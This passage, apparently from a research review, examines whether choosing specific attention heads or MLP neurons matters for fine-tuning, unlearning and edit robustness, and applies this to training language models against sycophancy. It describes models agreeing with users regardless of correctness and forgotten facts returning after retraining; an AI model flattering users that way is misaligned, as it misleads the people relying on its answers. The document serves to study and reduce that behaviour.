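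Yin and colleagues also trained each task using heads that LoFiT had selected for a different task. On TruthfulQA, this lowered accuracy by up to 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B the borrowed heads were sometimes worse than random ones. Borrowed heads also hurt performance on MQuAKE, but not on CLUTRR. This is better evidence for task-specific locations than the comparison with random heads alone, because the borrowed heads had already proved useful for another task.

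Yin and colleagues found that drawing random heads more often from the important layers worked worse than drawing them evenly from the whole model, so the advantage didn't come simply from choosing good layers.

LoFiT's selection differs from patching because it starts from the training task. A head's scaling factor shows whether making its existing output larger or smaller would reduce the loss. In the two-weight model, selecting by scaling factor would pick $w_1$ because scaling zero has no effect, even though an offset would work equally well at either weight. Yin and colleagues also tried ranking heads by the size of their trained offsets, but this averaged only half a point better than choosing heads at random. They suggest that scaling works better because it can only strengthen or weaken what a head already does, which may reduce overfitting.

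LoFiT also had few side effects. After training on TruthfulQA with LoFiT, Llama 2-7B-Chat averaged 60.5% on three other question-answering benchmarks, compared with 60.0% before training and 58.8% after LoRA. But Yin and colleagues don't report this test for randomly chosen heads, so the result may be due to the small number of trained values rather than the choice of heads.

### Unlearning when the location is known

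Random components can do well against ranked ones simply because the ranking is poor. To rule this out, researchers need to know where the relevant information is, which they can ensure by putting it in components they choose. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* for *unlearning*, training a model to forget particular information while keeping the rest.

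They first tested existing methods of ranking neurons, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct. The goal was to make each model forget 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. They trained the output vectors of 10% of the MLP neurons, chosen by one of three localization methods or at random. On their main measures of the balance between forgetting and retention, random selection did better than all three methods in both models. In later checks with other settings, one localization method did slightly better than random selection on one measure but worse on the other.

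For the controlled test, Lee and colleagues first taught each model only the information it was supposed to keep. They then taught it the rest by training only a random 10% of the neurons' output vectors, so they knew which weights had changed to store this second set. Finally, they made the model forget the second set by training either those same vectors or a different 10%.

The true location gave no clear advantage over a random one. In 16 comparisons, covering two models, four unlearning methods and two measures, the true location did better in nine and the random one in seven. None of the differences was statistically significant (every *p*-value was above 0.3).

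Lee and colleagues also trained each MLP's output to match the corresponding output in the model that had never learned the information. They did this because the unlearning methods train only the model's final output or an internal representation, which might have been too indirect to benefit from a known location. Training the wrong neurons still reproduced the MLP outputs about as well as training the right ones.

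The two-weight model predicts this result, but the experiment's design also made the symmetry likely. Both sets of neurons were random samples from the whole model, so they had a similar mix of layers and inputs. The result shows that one scattered set of neurons can substitute for another, but not that an early layer can substitute for a late one or that attention heads with different functions are interchangeable.

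### Forgetting that lasts

Lee and colleagues did not test whether the forgotten information came back after more training. In the two-weight model, this is the outcome that the choice of weight affects, and *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of the same effect in real models.

One account of how a model recalls a fact divides the process into two stages. In the *lookup* stage, certain MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream, such as the sport an athlete plays. In the *extraction* stage, later components turn that information into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to rank extraction components higher.

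Guo and colleagues located the lookup stage for athletes by finding the layers where the accuracy of probes for the correct sport rose rapidly. They then edited which sport three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes, training either the lookup MLPs or other components with the same number of weights. They report that their conclusions also held when they compared the lookup MLPs with randomly chosen components and with random MLPs.

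Training the lookup MLPs made the edits more robust in two ways:

- *New formats.* The training prompts asked the model to complete a sentence. When multiple-choice questions asked about the same athletes, the models with edited lookup MLPs gave the new answer far more often, beating the other methods by more than 40%.
- *Retraining.* Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered about 20% of the original knowledge if they had edited the lookup MLPs, and up to 63% if they had followed causal tracing.

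A possible explanation is that the model learned to give a different answer without losing the old information, much like a two-weight model in which $w_2$ cancels $w_1$. After edits based on causal tracing, a probe could still decode the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

The advantage did not hold in every task. When the task was to reassign every athlete in one sport to a different sport, most choices of components did about equally well. The retraining result comes from a single task, because in the others the facts were too easy or too hard to recover for a useful comparison. Localizing by effects on the output often did no better than training the whole model, which agrees with the findings of Hase and colleagues.

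In a later study, *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) controlled where models stored information and tested whether it returned after unlearning. They taught models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, confining each group's details to a different random 5% of most of the model's weights. They then compared existing unlearning methods with an "oracle" that trained only the weights holding the details to be forgotten.

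Location again mattered little for immediate forgetting. SimNPO, the best existing method, made the model forget email addresses almost as well as the oracle did, with slightly more damage to general ability. Yet the weights SimNPO changed most were hardly more likely than chance to store the addresses.

The oracle did better when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models to answer questions about other people and then asked about the forgotten ones. The models recovered fewer forgotten email addresses with the oracle than with any other method, but SimNPO was equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licences. The oracle and SimNPO also use different training objectives, so the advantage on email addresses may not come from location alone. A fair comparison would apply the oracle's objective to a random set of weights of the same size.

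Side effects may depend on the model as well as on which weights we train. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that, with the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms, models whose representations of different knowledge overlapped less could forget with less damage. This result is a reason to expect that training even a correct location will sometimes cause harm.

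### From single facts to sycophancy

Hase and colleagues' result doesn't carry over directly to sycophancy. A fact edit has to change the answer to a few closely related prompts, while training against sycophancy has to work across thousands of topics, and the right response depends on whether the user is correct. The result also concerns whole MLP layers, but most sycophancy research ranks attention heads.

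Location may matter more for sycophancy. Almost any head could add a constant bias towards "I'm sure", which would score well on a test that includes only correct first answers. To keep correct answers and change wrong ones, the model has to combine the user's claim with its stored knowledge, and fewer heads may have access to both.

So far the evidence gives this idea little support. Truthfulness, like sycophancy, is a tendency across many prompts, and tuning random heads kept 78% of LoFiT's gain on TruthfulQA, close to the four fifths that Wei Chen et al. found for sycophancy. The estimate from Wei Chen et al.'s accuracy figures also suggests that models corrected their wrong first answers at least as often after tuning random heads as after tuning selected ones. But TruthfulQA doesn't require a model to judge whether a user is right, and nobody has designed a sycophancy experiment to test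 this idea.

The results on robustness may be more relevant. Sixing Chen et al.'s (2026) opinion heads resemble the lookup stage, because they act before the model's answer is determined, and the answer retrieval heads resemble extraction. If the analogy holds, training the opinion heads should generalize better to new kinds of prompt than training heads with large direct effects on the output. Mytsyk and colleagues found poor transfer after tuning path-patched heads, which fits this prediction, but their high learning rate could also explain the result.

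Unlearning is an imperfect analogy for reducing sycophancy because the two differ in what the model should forget. Successful unlearning removes information, so it is a sign of failure if a probe can still recover the old fact. A model that resists sycophancy still needs to represent the user's opinion and whether that opinion is wrong. Recovering the opinion with a probe after training is therefore no evidence that the training was superficial, and researchers have to test robustness through behaviour.

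Researchers could adapt Guo and colleagues' retraining test to sycophancy. They could tune selected heads in one copy of a model and random heads in another until both were equally sycophantic, then train both copies to agree with users on half the topics and measure how much sycophancy returned on the other half. If it returned more slowly in the copy with selected heads tuned, the ranking would be useful even if both sets of heads had worked equally well at first. Retraining the copies on ordinary human preferences, which can reward agreement, would make the test more realistic.
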